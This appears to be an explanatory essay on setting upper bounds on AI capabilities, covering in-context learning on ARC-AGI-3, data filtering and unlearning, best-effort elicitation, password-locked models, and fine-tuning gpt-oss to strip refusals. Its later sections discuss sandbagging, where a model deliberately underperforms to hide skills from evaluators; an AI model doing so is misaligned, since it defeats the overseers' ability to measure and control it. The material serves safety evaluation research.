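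Lin and colleagues report that the 14-billion-parameter model matched GPT-5.2, a far more expensive system. Their comparison of model sizes used the saved copy that did best on the third attempt, which makes the results look somewhat better. The two test games also closely resemble the training games, since Mastermind is similar to Wordle with a different code. Still, the experiment shows that five games and 100 training steps can make a model noticeably better at learning from its context. A developer could therefore add this ability with little training, and a measurement taken before that training would no longer apply.

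### Unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests learning by trial on a larger scale. It consists of games on a 64-by-64 grid, whereas ARC-AGI-2 used static puzzles. According to the paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player is "never told the objective nor provided instructions", and so has to press things, see what changes, work out the goal and then reach it. Later levels recombine the mechanics of earlier ones. There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones that the organisers use for official scores, and 55 private ones for competitions.

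The scoring rewards players who learn from few actions. *Schema* (2026) gives the formula for a game with L levels when the player completes the first k:

```
completion  =  (1 + 2 + ... + k) / (1 + 2 + ... + L)
efficiency  =  sum over completed levels of  l × min(1.15, (h / a)²)  / (1 + 2 + ... + L)
score       =  the smaller of the two
```

Here l is the level number, h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the player took. Suppose a game has six levels and a model completes the first three, using twice as many actions as the baseline each time. Completion is 6/21, or 29%, but each completed level earns a quarter of its weight, so the score is 7%. Thinking for a long time between actions does not lower the score.

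People could solve all the games in ARC-AGI-3 when the benchmark came out. The best model scored 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. A revision the following month put the best score at 0.50%. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By late July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

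On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one set of supporting software and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The first, the Standard harness, is the same for every company's models, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The second, the Provider Adapter harness, uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and compresses a long conversation into a shorter record (compaction).

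| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings. At the same setting, the gap is between 36 and 81 points. With its reasoning preserved, Astra scored almost the same however much effort it used, so memory seems to have been the main constraint under the Standard harness.

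OpenAI had already noticed this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official software at the time deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model could still see its recent moves and some brief notes, but not its earlier reasoning, so it had to work out the game again at every turn. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that preserving the reasoning and using compaction raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI ran that test itself, but ARC Prize's results for Astra support the same conclusion.

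François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepts general settings that any customer can use but rules out software built for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Scores obtained with such software can be very misleading. With a hand-made harness, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness's makers knew and 0% on one they didn't.

Astra also learned from fewer actions than people did. With its reasoning preserved and effort at the maximum, it beat the median human player on 96% of levels, counting only people who finished the level. Before the release, ARC Prize had expected models to need much more exploration than people. The early bandit results would have suggested the same, but both now look out of date, at least for games like these.

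As with ARC-AGI-2, some of the gain may come from practice on similar material, since Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor than it had on ARC-AGI-3. In one game with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move, but it scored below its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. The games in ARC-AGI-3 also have fixed rules and definite goals, so a high score is weaker evidence that a model can learn an office job, where the rules are vague and feedback may arrive months later.

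### A fresh model and a model in use

People usually test a new model with an empty context, which measures π(task, empty history). After a few weeks of work with a permanent record, the customer is using π(task, long history). The weights and the task are the same, but performance can be very different, so a specification based on the original test may no longer describe the system.

The difference can go well beyond a higher score. In one ARC-AGI-3 experiment, Astra could write and run its own code. In a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program called `maze_solver.py`, then added others to handle combat and predict the movements of patrols. By the later levels, the system included a small library of software that a tester could not have examined at the start, because it didn't exist yet.

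Long use can also make a model worse. Qwen-3.5-9B tended to repeat failed programs because they were in its prompt, even when the prompt labelled all of them as failures. In the writing task, Self-Refine's results stopped improving and then got worse, which Song and colleagues think was due to its growing context. A complaint sorter with a long record of past decisions might start making a mistake in its first week and keep making it. Two customers who bought identical models on the same day could soon have systems that treat the same complaint differently.

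One response is to test the model after realistic amounts of use, say after 10, 100 and 1,000 tasks. This would give a buyer a reasonable idea of typical performance. It would be less useful for setting an upper limit on what the model can do, because possible histories of use are as hard to enumerate as possible prompts.

Barnett and Thiergart therefore have reason to doubt that a system learning on its own has a "fixed capability profile", but the experiments don't yet show how much its capabilities can change. Getting better at Mastermind and grid games is far from acquiring a dangerous skill, and in other tests some of the improvement came from finding answers the model could already produce. The evidence is strongest where the environment keeps giving informative feedback, and a model working in a sealed setting without feedback has less to learn from.

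### Context length, clearing and saved notes

The context window limits how much experience a model can use. Lin and colleagues restricted ORBIT to three attempts per game because their models' window held only 32,768 tokens. If each attempt at a task takes 10,000 tokens, that window can hold three attempts, while a 2-million-token window can hold 200. *Benchmarking General-Purpose In-Context Learning* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a larger context or memory may improve this kind of learning more than additional parameters would.

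Whatever a model learns in context also disappears when somebody clears the context. The weights haven't changed, so the next session starts from the same place as the first. This is a nuisance to a user who has spent a week correcting the model, but it makes the system easier to specify. An operator who clears the context after every task keeps the system close to the condition in which it was tested, but loses any improvement from use.

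Systems that need to keep what they learned save notes, summaries or programs outside the context window, and their later performance depends on what they saved. A summary may omit an important observation, as can happen in the Standard harness if Astra doesn't write it down. A mistaken note can cause errors in every later session that uses it, and a new set of notes can change the system's behaviour without any update from the developer.

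Under the Standard harness, Astra's notes are at least visible, and an inspector could check one such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" against the game. Under the Provider Adapter harness, where Astra scored 99.9%, ARC Prize couldn't see the reasoning that passed from one request to the next.

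## Withholding knowledge in training and supplying it in the prompt

If a prompt can only draw on what a model learned in pretraining, a model that was never trained on a subject should stay bad at it, whatever its prompt contains. Researchers can test this by leaving a subject out of the training text, checking that the model knows little about it, and then putting the missing material in the prompt. If the model still failed, developers could rule out a skill by leaving the relevant material out of the training text. The Bayesian account of in-context learning gives some reason to expect this failure, since under it no number of examples can bring out a task that pretraining gave zero weight.

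### Two ways to remove a subject

Data filtering removes text about a subject before pretraining begins. Developers usually run a classifier, a program that labels text by topic, over the corpus and drop whatever it flags. Unlearning changes the weights of a model already trained on the text so that it loses the unwanted knowledge and keeps the rest. This takes much less computation than training a new model, but the knowledge tends to come back easily.

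Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medicine, as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, and tried to keep biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Some models lost whole documents, and others lost only the medical tokens within documents, because a page about something else can contain a useful medical sentence. (GPT-2 picked up its French partly from phrases quoted in English pages.)

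The largest filtered models scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. Removing tokens from the training data lowered biology scores slightly and had no effect on other subjects. On medical text, the largest model trained with tokens removed did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one 7,000th of the computation. When whole documents were removed instead, the largest model matched an unfiltered model trained with about one 30th of the computation. Both methods had a larger effect on larger models, but the largest model tested had 1.8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

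Rathi and Radford also measured how much medical text each model needed in later training to catch up with a model trained on unfiltered data. At the largest size, a model that had gone through unlearning needed one-thirteenth as many tokens as one trained without the medical tokens.

### Filtered models with an open book

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered the training data of a larger model and then supplied some of the missing knowledge in the prompt. They filtered out biology that could be relevant to biological weapons, and measured the model's knowledge of it with a public benchmark of related but harmless questions. To build the filter, they had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 scientific documents. The stricter version dropped any document containing at least two of those terms, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. A less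 strict version passed some of the flagged documents to a classifier and kept those it cleared. The classifier used less than 1% of the computation that training did.

The models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens of filtered or unfiltered data. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the original benchmark, so O'Brien and colleagues kept only questions that other models couldn't guess from the options. On a version that scored each answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did better on the multiple-choice version, but still worse than the unfiltered model. The filtered models showed no apparent loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

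The filtered models also substantially resisted fine-tuning on the missing subject through 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of related text. That is more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens isn't a large amount. It is about one 1,800th of the text used in the original training. They suspect that good text on a dangerous subject would be harder to obtain than computing power, but leave that question for future work.

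The test with supplied text used 1,000 abstracts of biology papers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a multiple-choice question about each. In the closed-book version, the model saw only the question. In the open-book version, it also saw the abstract, which contained the answer. The filtered models did well on the open-book version, so leaving the subject out of training did not stop them from answering when the prompt supplied the information.

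However, Claude was told to write questions that non-experts would find hard on their own but trivial with the abstract in front of them. A model can answer such a question by finding the right sentence and matching it to an option, which requires reading skills that the filter did not remove. The result shows that a model can use facts it did not see in training, but it provides little evidence about whether a model can learn a skill from a document.

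Circuit breaking, a different safeguard, did better on the open-book test. It is further training that scrambles a network's internal activity when the network processes unwanted kinds of text. Models with circuit breaking resisted answering even when the answer was in the prompt, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall. But no model, with or without these safeguards, withstood fine-tuning combined with text supplied in the prompt.

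Whether a model should refuse to use knowledge supplied in the prompt depends on why that knowledge was removed from the model. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) studies whether unlearning damages a model's ability to use the forgotten knowledge when a user provides it. Suppose a publisher gets a book removed from a model's weights, and a reader who owns the book pastes in a chapter and asks for a summary. Most people would want the model to be able to summarize it.

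### The argument that removed knowledge returns

A year before the filtering experiment, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, had argued that removed knowledge can come back through the context. Their paper reports no experiments. Its argument has four steps:

1. At best, unlearning produces a model that behaves as if it had never trained on the unwanted material.
2. Such a model keeps the simpler knowledge that the unwanted knowledge is made of, because permitted tasks need it too.
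3. A prompt can explain how to put the simpler pieces together.
4. A model that learns well from its context can then reason as if nothing had been removed.

In symbols, let M be the original model, M̂ the model after unlearning, and X̂ the questions it should no longer be able to answer. The claim is that some added text restores the old answers:

```
M(X̂)  ≈  M̂(prompt + X̂)
```

Their example is a small world with six basic features: ears, eyes, tail, big, striped, and gallops. Anything with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat. A big, striped cat is a tiger, and anything big and striped that gallops is a zebra. If a developer removes "tiger" perfectly, the model still has the concept "cat", and it still has "big" and "striped" because the definition of a zebra uses them. A user can then write that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again. To prevent this,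 the developer would also have to remove "striped", and the model would lose the concept of a zebra.

The first step is true by definition, at least for the strictest kind of unlearning, which must produce a model that matches one trained from scratch without the material. The argument therefore applies to filtering too. The second step is plausible for most subjects, since dangerous knowledge usually draws on ordinary science. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) supports this step, arguing that the safe text left after filtering can still support the filtered task, and that the *Deep Ignorance* models' resistance to retraining may not be due solely to the missing information.

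The later steps of the argument are less secure. "A tiger is a big, striped cat" works because the definition is very short and the model already has the concepts in it. Shumailov and colleagues concede that descriptions alone don't fully solve some tasks, but don't say which ones. They conclude that developers also need to filter a model's inputs and outputs, though they expect this filtering to have limits too.

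### When the prerequisites are missing too

The argument is weaker when the model also lacks the background needed to understand the explanation. Suppose explaining a term takes three other unfamiliar terms, each of those takes three more, and so on for five levels before the model reaches words it knows. The prompt then has to define 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364 terms. At 200 tokens each, the definitions take about 73,000 tokens, which many current models could accept. The main obstacle is probably that the model has to use definitions it has only just read to understand further definitions, rather than the length of the prompt.

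Some evidence suggests that models have difficulty using knowledge supplied only in the prompt. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports that a model can represent a new meaning internally after reading about it in the context, yet may not be able to use it flexibly. Writing a chain of thought seems to partly solve the problem.

Models trained only on old text are the best example of missing background knowledge. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. For comparison, they trained a model of the same design on text from the modern web. Filtering by date removes many subjects at once, including nearly everything written about digital computers and programming languages.

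They gave pairs of old-text and modern models of various sizes a standard test of Python programming, with a few randomly chosen Python functions in the prompt as examples. Each model had 100 attempts at every problem, and one correct attempt counted as solving it. This is a generous standard, since a model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt has a 63% chance of solving the problem (1 − 0.99^100).

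The old-text models still did far worse than the modern ones. Every correct program was either a single line, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to an example. In the most impressive case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write the decoder. It copied the encoder and changed a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests some understanding of inverse functions. They may be right, but one correct edit in up to 100 attempts is weak evidence.

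Other differences between the models also contributed to the gap. The old text was full of errors from transcribing scanned pages. In a separate comparison, models trained on such text learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions, or 70% after simple cleaning. The date filter also let through some later text, so the model knew some details of the Second World War. But talkie did about as well as its modern twin on basic language and number tasks, so poor text can't easily explain all of the difference in programming. The old-text models improved steadily with size, so a larger one might do much better. The prompt contained only example programs, and a programming textbook might have helped more.

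A more informative experiment would vary how much background a model lacks and then measure how much different documents restore. Two papers cover parts of this. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) varies the context by giving different lengths of text and different numbers of worked questions to models that have gone through unlearning. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) varies how much material is missing from training. In one experiment, the share of astronomy text left in training ranged from all of it to none. In another, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with only 3% of the usual documents on the programming language Rust. When the rest were added back, the model learned Rust with a fraction of the usual training. However, the model received those documents through further training, so the experiment doesn't show what they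 would have done in a prompt.

*Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) tested the value of prerequisite knowledge, also through training rather than prompting. A model learned more from a new document when it was also trained on synthetic textbooks covering the background needed to understand it, and the gain was largest on questions that required inference. If prompts work the same way, a library that includes introductory textbooks should restore more of what was withheld than one with only specialist papers.

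### Skills and information that a document may not supply

Some knowledge rarely appears in documents. A recipe may tell a baker to knead the dough until it feels right, which is little help to someone who doesn't know how it should feel. Filtering the training data can't remove knowledge that was never written down, and a prompt can't supply it by quoting a manual. A model might learn some of it if it can practise and see the results.

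Supplying written knowledge may not be enough, because a model also has to turn it into action. *MLS-Bench* (2026) tested this with AI agents doing machine-learning research. In separate trials, the agents received a web search tool, detailed derivations from earlier papers, or background from textbooks. The gains were generally modest and were larger for stronger models, and ordinary trial and revision improved results as much. *MLS-Bench* concludes that the agents mainly lacked the ability to turn knowledge into testable hypotheses. Their training data had not been filtered to withhold this knowledge, so they probably knew much of the material already. The textbooks would have given more new information to a model that didn't.

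The user also has to know the information or be able to find it. In the tiger example, the user already knows what a tiger is and tells the model. A user with only a vague goal might not know which definition to write or which paper to look for. A search tool can help by letting the model look for the material itself. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the user could also search without the model, so a model with this tool is likely to add little. That seems right for their open-book questions, which a non-expert could answer from the abstract. It is less convincing for a long technical manual that the user can't follow and the model can explain.

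### What a model can do unaided and with a library

These results suggest giving separate limits for what a model can do on its own and what it can do with a particular collection of documents. In the terms of a budgeted capability, with the same limits on prompt length and search effort:

```
unaided(X)     =  best success rate on task X, over prompts that
                  add no information about how to do X

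library(X, D)  =  best success rate on task X, over prompts that
                  may also contain text from the collection D
```

The second figure can't be lower than the first, because a prompt can omit the collection. Filtering mainly lowers the first figure, and it lowers the second only where the collection doesn't make up for what the model missed in training or where the model can't use what the collection contains.

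Gemini 1.5 Flash could hardly translate into Kalamang unaided but did much better with a grammar book of the language in its prompt. A few well-chosen sentences worked even better, so finding the best score a model can reach with a given collection of material requires trying different selections from it.

A developer who controls the training text has better evidence for a claim about the model's unaided performance than a tester with a list of failed prompts. That evidence is still imperfect because, as *DETER* (2026) notes, any document a classifier misses stays in the pretraining text. An evaluator can also check the claim by fine-tuning the model.

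A model's score with a document library can change whenever somebody adds a document, even if the weights stay the same. A specification that includes this score therefore has to name the collection as well as the model version. This is practical for a company whose model answers questions from a fixed set of manuals, because testers can read the manuals and test the model with them. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a related arrangement for models that stay on the developer's own servers, in which only trusted users can access a database on a sensitive subject. If a model has open web access, or anyone can download its weights, the developer has no fixed collection to test.

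## Setting upper bounds by fine-tuning and best-effort elicitation

Developers who want to show that a model lacks a skill can try as hard as possible to bring it out and report that they failed. They can search for better prompts, give the model tools, let it try many times and fine-tune it on the task itself. If none of that works, they argue, somebody typing an ordinary prompt won't get the skill out either. This is the main practical reply to the claim that nobody can set an upper limit on what a general model can do. It has three premises:

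1. Fine-tuning brings out at least as much as prompting does.
2. The evaluators try at least as hard as anyone who will use the model.
3. The model doesn't underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

If all of them hold, the evaluators' best score is a ceiling on everyone else's:

```
best score any user reaches  ≤  best score the evaluators reach
```

An upper bound set by fine-tuning may be much too high, because fine-tuning can teach a model something new and so raise its score above what any prompt would reach. When a model succeeds after training on the task, evaluators can't easily tell whether it already had the skill or learned it in training. Failure is more informative, because if a model still fails after that training, a prompt is unlikely to do better.

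### Steps in an elicitation effort

The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes methods that leave the weights unchanged. Evaluators can add two kinds of training to them, and a full effort might go like this:

1. Ask the question plainly, record the score as a baseline and run a small pilot study.
2. Read the failures and fix any that have nothing to do with the skill, such as correct answers in the wrong format.
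3. Try prompts that ask the model to plan, split up the task or write a chain of thought.
4. Give the model tools, such as a command line, a Python interpreter and web access.
5. Collect several answers and keep the best, or use scaffolding that has the model revise its work. Several copies of the model can also criticise one another.
6. Fine-tune the model on demonstrations, which are good worked answers to similar tasks.
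7. If nobody can write good answers but somebody can recognise them, reward the model for them with reinforcement learning.

The protocol also warns against letting test material leak into the tuning, and the institute's researchers report methods that failed as well as those that worked.

How far evaluators need to go depends on which attackers they are worried about. The UK AI Security Institute notes that attackers differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power. Somebody who knows no biology may be unable to judge which of ten answers is right, so an effort that stops at step 3 might be a fair test of what a curious amateur could do, but it would be a poor test of what a government could do. Barnett and Thiergart add that evaluators can only guess at the skill of state attackers, because that information is secret.

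### Abilities locked behind a password

To test whether these methods work, researchers need a model known to have a skill it doesn't show. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built such models by training each one to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. For example, a model with 7 billion parameters imitated the poor code of a model with 1 billion unless it saw the password. They then tried to recover the strong answers without the password. The score with the password showed how much performance there was to recover.

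Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, a single worked answer was often enough. A multiple-choice test of general knowledge took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries so little information. On a fourth task, explaining what was wrong with a piece of code, the models improved quickly but stopped improving well below their score with the password.

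Training on one branch of mathematics also restored performance on the others. This usually worked even when each subject had its own password, though results on the general-knowledge test varied by subject. That is encouraging because evaluators will rarely have demonstrations of every capability that might be hidden. However, training on a subject outside the locked ones wasn't very effective, so training on harmless related material may not be enough.

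When the demonstrations were worked answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but worse than they did with the password, and adding more demonstrations didn't bring them up to that level. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this result weakens conclusions from tests such as one by Anthropic, which tried to bring out Claude 3's dangerous skills by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude.

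If good demonstrations don't exist, evaluators have to rely on rewards. In one method the researchers tried, the model answers 640 problems, is fine-tuned on the best 64 answers, and repeats this 50 times. If a locked model gets 5% of the problems right, the first round produces about 32 correct answers, which make up about half of the training set. If it gets only one problem in 100,000 right, there is a 73% chance (0.99999^32,000) that all 32,000 of its attempts over the 50 rounds are wrong, which would leave it no correct answers to learn from.

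The experiments fit this arithmetic. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the performance on programming and code criticism, but only when the model's visible behaviour was good enough initially. It did worse on mathematics with models that imitated the 1-billion-parameter model, which is very bad at mathematics, and it failed with a model that produced random tokens.

Skills that exceed those of human experts are the hardest to rule out, because nobody can demonstrate them. Barnett and Thiergart make this objection about new kinds of software vulnerability, which a model might identify and people might not. Software attacks are probably not the hardest case, though, because a computer can check whether an attack worked, so training may be able to use rewards instead of demonstrations. It is much harder to reward a plan whose success only becomes clear after a year.

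### What password locks leave out

These experiments don't settle whether fine-tuning would expose a model that sandbags for its own reasons. A lock is a simple rule, and the hidden skill is easy to recover because the researchers had just trained the model in it. Greenblatt and colleagues partly tested this with small transformers that were locked from the start of training. Unlocking these took two to four times as many demonstrations, though still few.

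*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) similarly warns that, although training-based elicitation worked in its study, password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of goals they developed or reasoning in their context. The study also had only ten test models and one team looking for sandbagging. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) goes further and argues that success on an easy lock does not show that the method is strong. Its researchers built test models in stages, adding resistance first to prompting and then to further training. They also point out that such a model must keep the skill it is hiding, since otherwise evaluators would have nothing to find.

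Models trained to hide their abilities more robustly will allow fairer tests of elicitation methods. For now, if a model still performs poorly after fine-tuning on good demonstrations, that is fairly strong evidence that it isn't crudely concealing the ability. It is unclear how well fine-tuning would work on a model that reasons about when to hold back.

### Whether fine-tuning reaches as far as prompting

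A fine-tuned model can do worse than a prompted one even when nothing is hidden and both receive the same information. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared the two using facts that couldn't have been in the pretraining text. The researchers either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on the facts or put them in its prompt, then asked it questions that required some inference.

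One set of 3,600 training sentences described fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". Half the celebrities always appeared with the name first and the description second. For these, the test gave the description and scored four possible names. With the sentences in its prompt, the model was almost always right. After fine-tuning on them, it was almost always wrong, and it kept choosing names that had come second in other training sentences. The original model, which had never seen the sentences, scored about 25%, the same as guessing, so fine-tuning had made the model look less capable.

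The gap was smaller in other tests. When the model had to reverse invented comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", prompting had a smaller advantage over fine-tuning. The largest test took connected facts about 110 kinds of animals and objects, replaced the words with nonsense words, and spread the facts over 2,200 short articles. Prompting did moderately better on this test, but neither method did well on a category when the articles gave only one fact about it. Prompting also did better in a preliminary test with a made-up mathematical procedure, which is closer to a skill than to a fact, especially when there were few examples.

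Lampinen and colleagues closed most of the gap between fine-tuning and prompting by expanding the fine-tuning data. They had a language model read the training material in its prompt and write out rephrasings, reversals and further inferences to add to it. The fine-tuned model then did about as well as the prompted one, and sometimes better. So fine-tuning can match prompting, but only if evaluators prepare the data well.

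A simpler repair is to test both the original model and the fine-tuned one, each with and without the relevant documents in the prompt, and report the best score. That score can't be lower than what the original model achieves with those documents. The premise is therefore safe if an evaluation combines both methods, but not if it fine-tunes a model and then asks it questions without the documents. In the filtering experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, no safeguard withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. Evaluators still have to choose the documents, and a user may have one that the evaluators didn't think of.

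### The benchmark that went from 5% to 71%

The best-known example of too little elicitation effort concerns hacking. In 2024 Meta released CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark whose tasks include finding and exploiting flaws in short programs. The models tested did badly, and Meta concluded that they weren't likely to disrupt cyberattack or defence in their present state.

Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, thought the test was unrealistically hard. It gave the model a whole source file and asked for a single string that would break the program, with no room for reasoning. They built scaffolding called Naptime, which lets a model browse the code, run Python scripts, watch the program in a debugger and have its solution checked automatically. The model could take up to 16 steps per attempt. The table gives average scores, including partial credit, on the "buffer overflow"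 tests, where the model has to feed a program more data than it has room for.

| Model | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Original prompt, best of 20 | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, best of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1% | 19% | 4% | 21% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2% | 20% | 71% | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0% | 1% | 1% | 26% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1% | 2% | 40% | 99% |

Meta had reported 5% for GPT-4 Turbo, and Glazunov and Brand got 2% when they repeated its test. Retries alone raised the score to 20%, but each success earned only partial credit. Most of the improvement therefore came from the tools and the chance to reason and correct mistakes. The weaker models gained much less, which suggests that the scaffolding helped models use skills they already had.

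But Naptime wasn't a best effort either. The two security experts behind it set out to correct an underestimate and still underestimated one of the models they tested. Their prompt didn't say that the model had to find and exploit a vulnerability. Adding one sentence that said so raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's best-of-20 score from 26% to as much as 72%.

Effort can also inflate a score. In a second set of tests, where the model had to make a program crash, Glazunov and Brand noticed that many of the programs had an unintended, much easier way to crash. When they removed it, GPT-4 Turbo's best-of-20 score fell from 76% to 55%.

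The original 5% was a poor upper bound because the test ruled out methods that any serious attacker would use. Competent evaluators would have used them, so the case is stronger evidence against treating a quick benchmark score as a limit than against best-effort elicitation. However, a reader could not tell from the score alone how thorough the elicitation had been. Glazunov and Brand also warned against reading too much into their own high scores, since each test program was small and certain to contain a flaw, whereas much of the work in practice is finding where to look.

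### Gains after training

Rises as large as GPT-4 Turbo's may be rare, but smaller improvements after training are common. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put many such improvements on one scale. They asked how much more computation developers would have needed in training to get the same improvement without the new technique:

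```
compute-equivalent gain  =  C′ / C
```

Here C is the computation used to train the model, and C′ is the computation that would be needed to match the improved score by training alone. For example, a model with 6 billion parameters proposed 100 solutions to each of a set of maths problems, and a fine-tuned copy picked the most promising. Together they beat a fine-tuned model with 175 billion parameters that answered without this selection step. The larger model took about 26 times as much computation to train, so the gain was at least 26.

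| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of each use, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one set of language tests, less on others | None | 5 to 50 |
| Chain of thought | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 |
| Learning to use a web browser | Over 13 on a question-answering test | About 0.01% | 1 |
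| Learning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on tests of facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | 1 |
| Choosing among 100 solutions | Over 26 on a maths test | About 0.05% | 200 |

Many people can afford these techniques. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation for training GPT-4 cost about $50 million, so 1% of that is $500,000 and 0.01% is $5,000. Evaluators can't assume that only a handful of large companies could improve a model after its release, particularly if anyone can download the weights.

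The estimates are rough. Davidson and colleagues took their data from other people's papers, and a gain on one test may not carry over to others. They consider some estimates in one group implausibly high, and that group includes a figure of 1.2 million for one combination of techniques on a maths test. They also don't know how much total improvement several techniques would give together.

The table may also overstate the gains still available, since developers now train models to write chains of thought and use tools. Barnett and Thiergart tentatively suggest that future systems may depend less on special scaffolding, which would make their capabilities easier to elicit. But the software around a model can still greatly affect its performance, as GPT-6 Astra's differing scores under the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses showed.

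### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before OpenAI released its two gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger one, with 120 billion parameters, as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the attempt. The researchers imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a budget of, say, several million dollars of computing time, who could train the model further but couldn't have built it from scratch.

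First they used reinforcement learning to train the model to comply with unsafe requests, until it refused almost none. Then they trained it in biology and hacking. For biology, they gave it a web browser, existing question sets and laboratory procedures to which another model had added errors. For hacking, they gave it a command line and 264 practice challenges from security competitions, and blocked websites that contained the solutions.

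The retrained gpt-oss was compared with OpenAI o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below the "High" level in its safety framework. A model reaches that level in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and scored lower on the others. On outside biology tests, the two were about equal. In hacking, the extra training helped only slightly, and gpt-oss stayed below o3. Without hints, none of the models solved any of five simulated networks.

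Other methods added little. Having many copies of the model vote on multiple-choice biology questions didn't help. On hacking challenges, fine-tuning on successful solutions and having the model choose among several possible next steps raised scores by at most four percentage points. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. Someone searching public source code for flaws might make that many attempts unnoticed, but someone attacking a live system probably couldn't.

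OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concludes that, even after this fine-tuning, the model "did not reach High capability" in biology and chemistry or in hacking. This wording is more careful than "cannot" because it describes a test result. The conclusion depends partly on OpenAI's earlier judgment of o3, since scoring below o3 shows that a model is under the threshold only if o3 is under it too. If OpenAI under-elicited o3, that error carries over to its conclusion about gpt-oss.

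The premise about effort looks plausible for the day of the release, since few attackers had training methods as good as OpenAI's. But Wallace and colleagues list several ways they may have fallen short. Their training sets were fairly small and included no attacks on previously unknown flaws in real software. They used simple scaffolding, although other researchers had done better with systems that delegate parts of a task to several agents. OpenAI had also filtered some hazardous material out of the pretraining data, and an attacker might put it back.

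The premise weakens over time. Nobody can recall downloaded weights, so the attackers who matter include those who will use better methods years later.

### Long, messy tasks

Benchmarks have to run automatically on hundreds of tasks, so they leave out some kinds of effort. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue for adding long, realistic tasks that researchers run once or a few times and study closely. People may step in when the agent hits an obstacle unrelated to the skill being tested, such as a CAPTCHA. One Anthropic experiment, in which agents wrote a C compiler, cost about $20,000, too much to repeat for hundreds of tasks in a benchmark.

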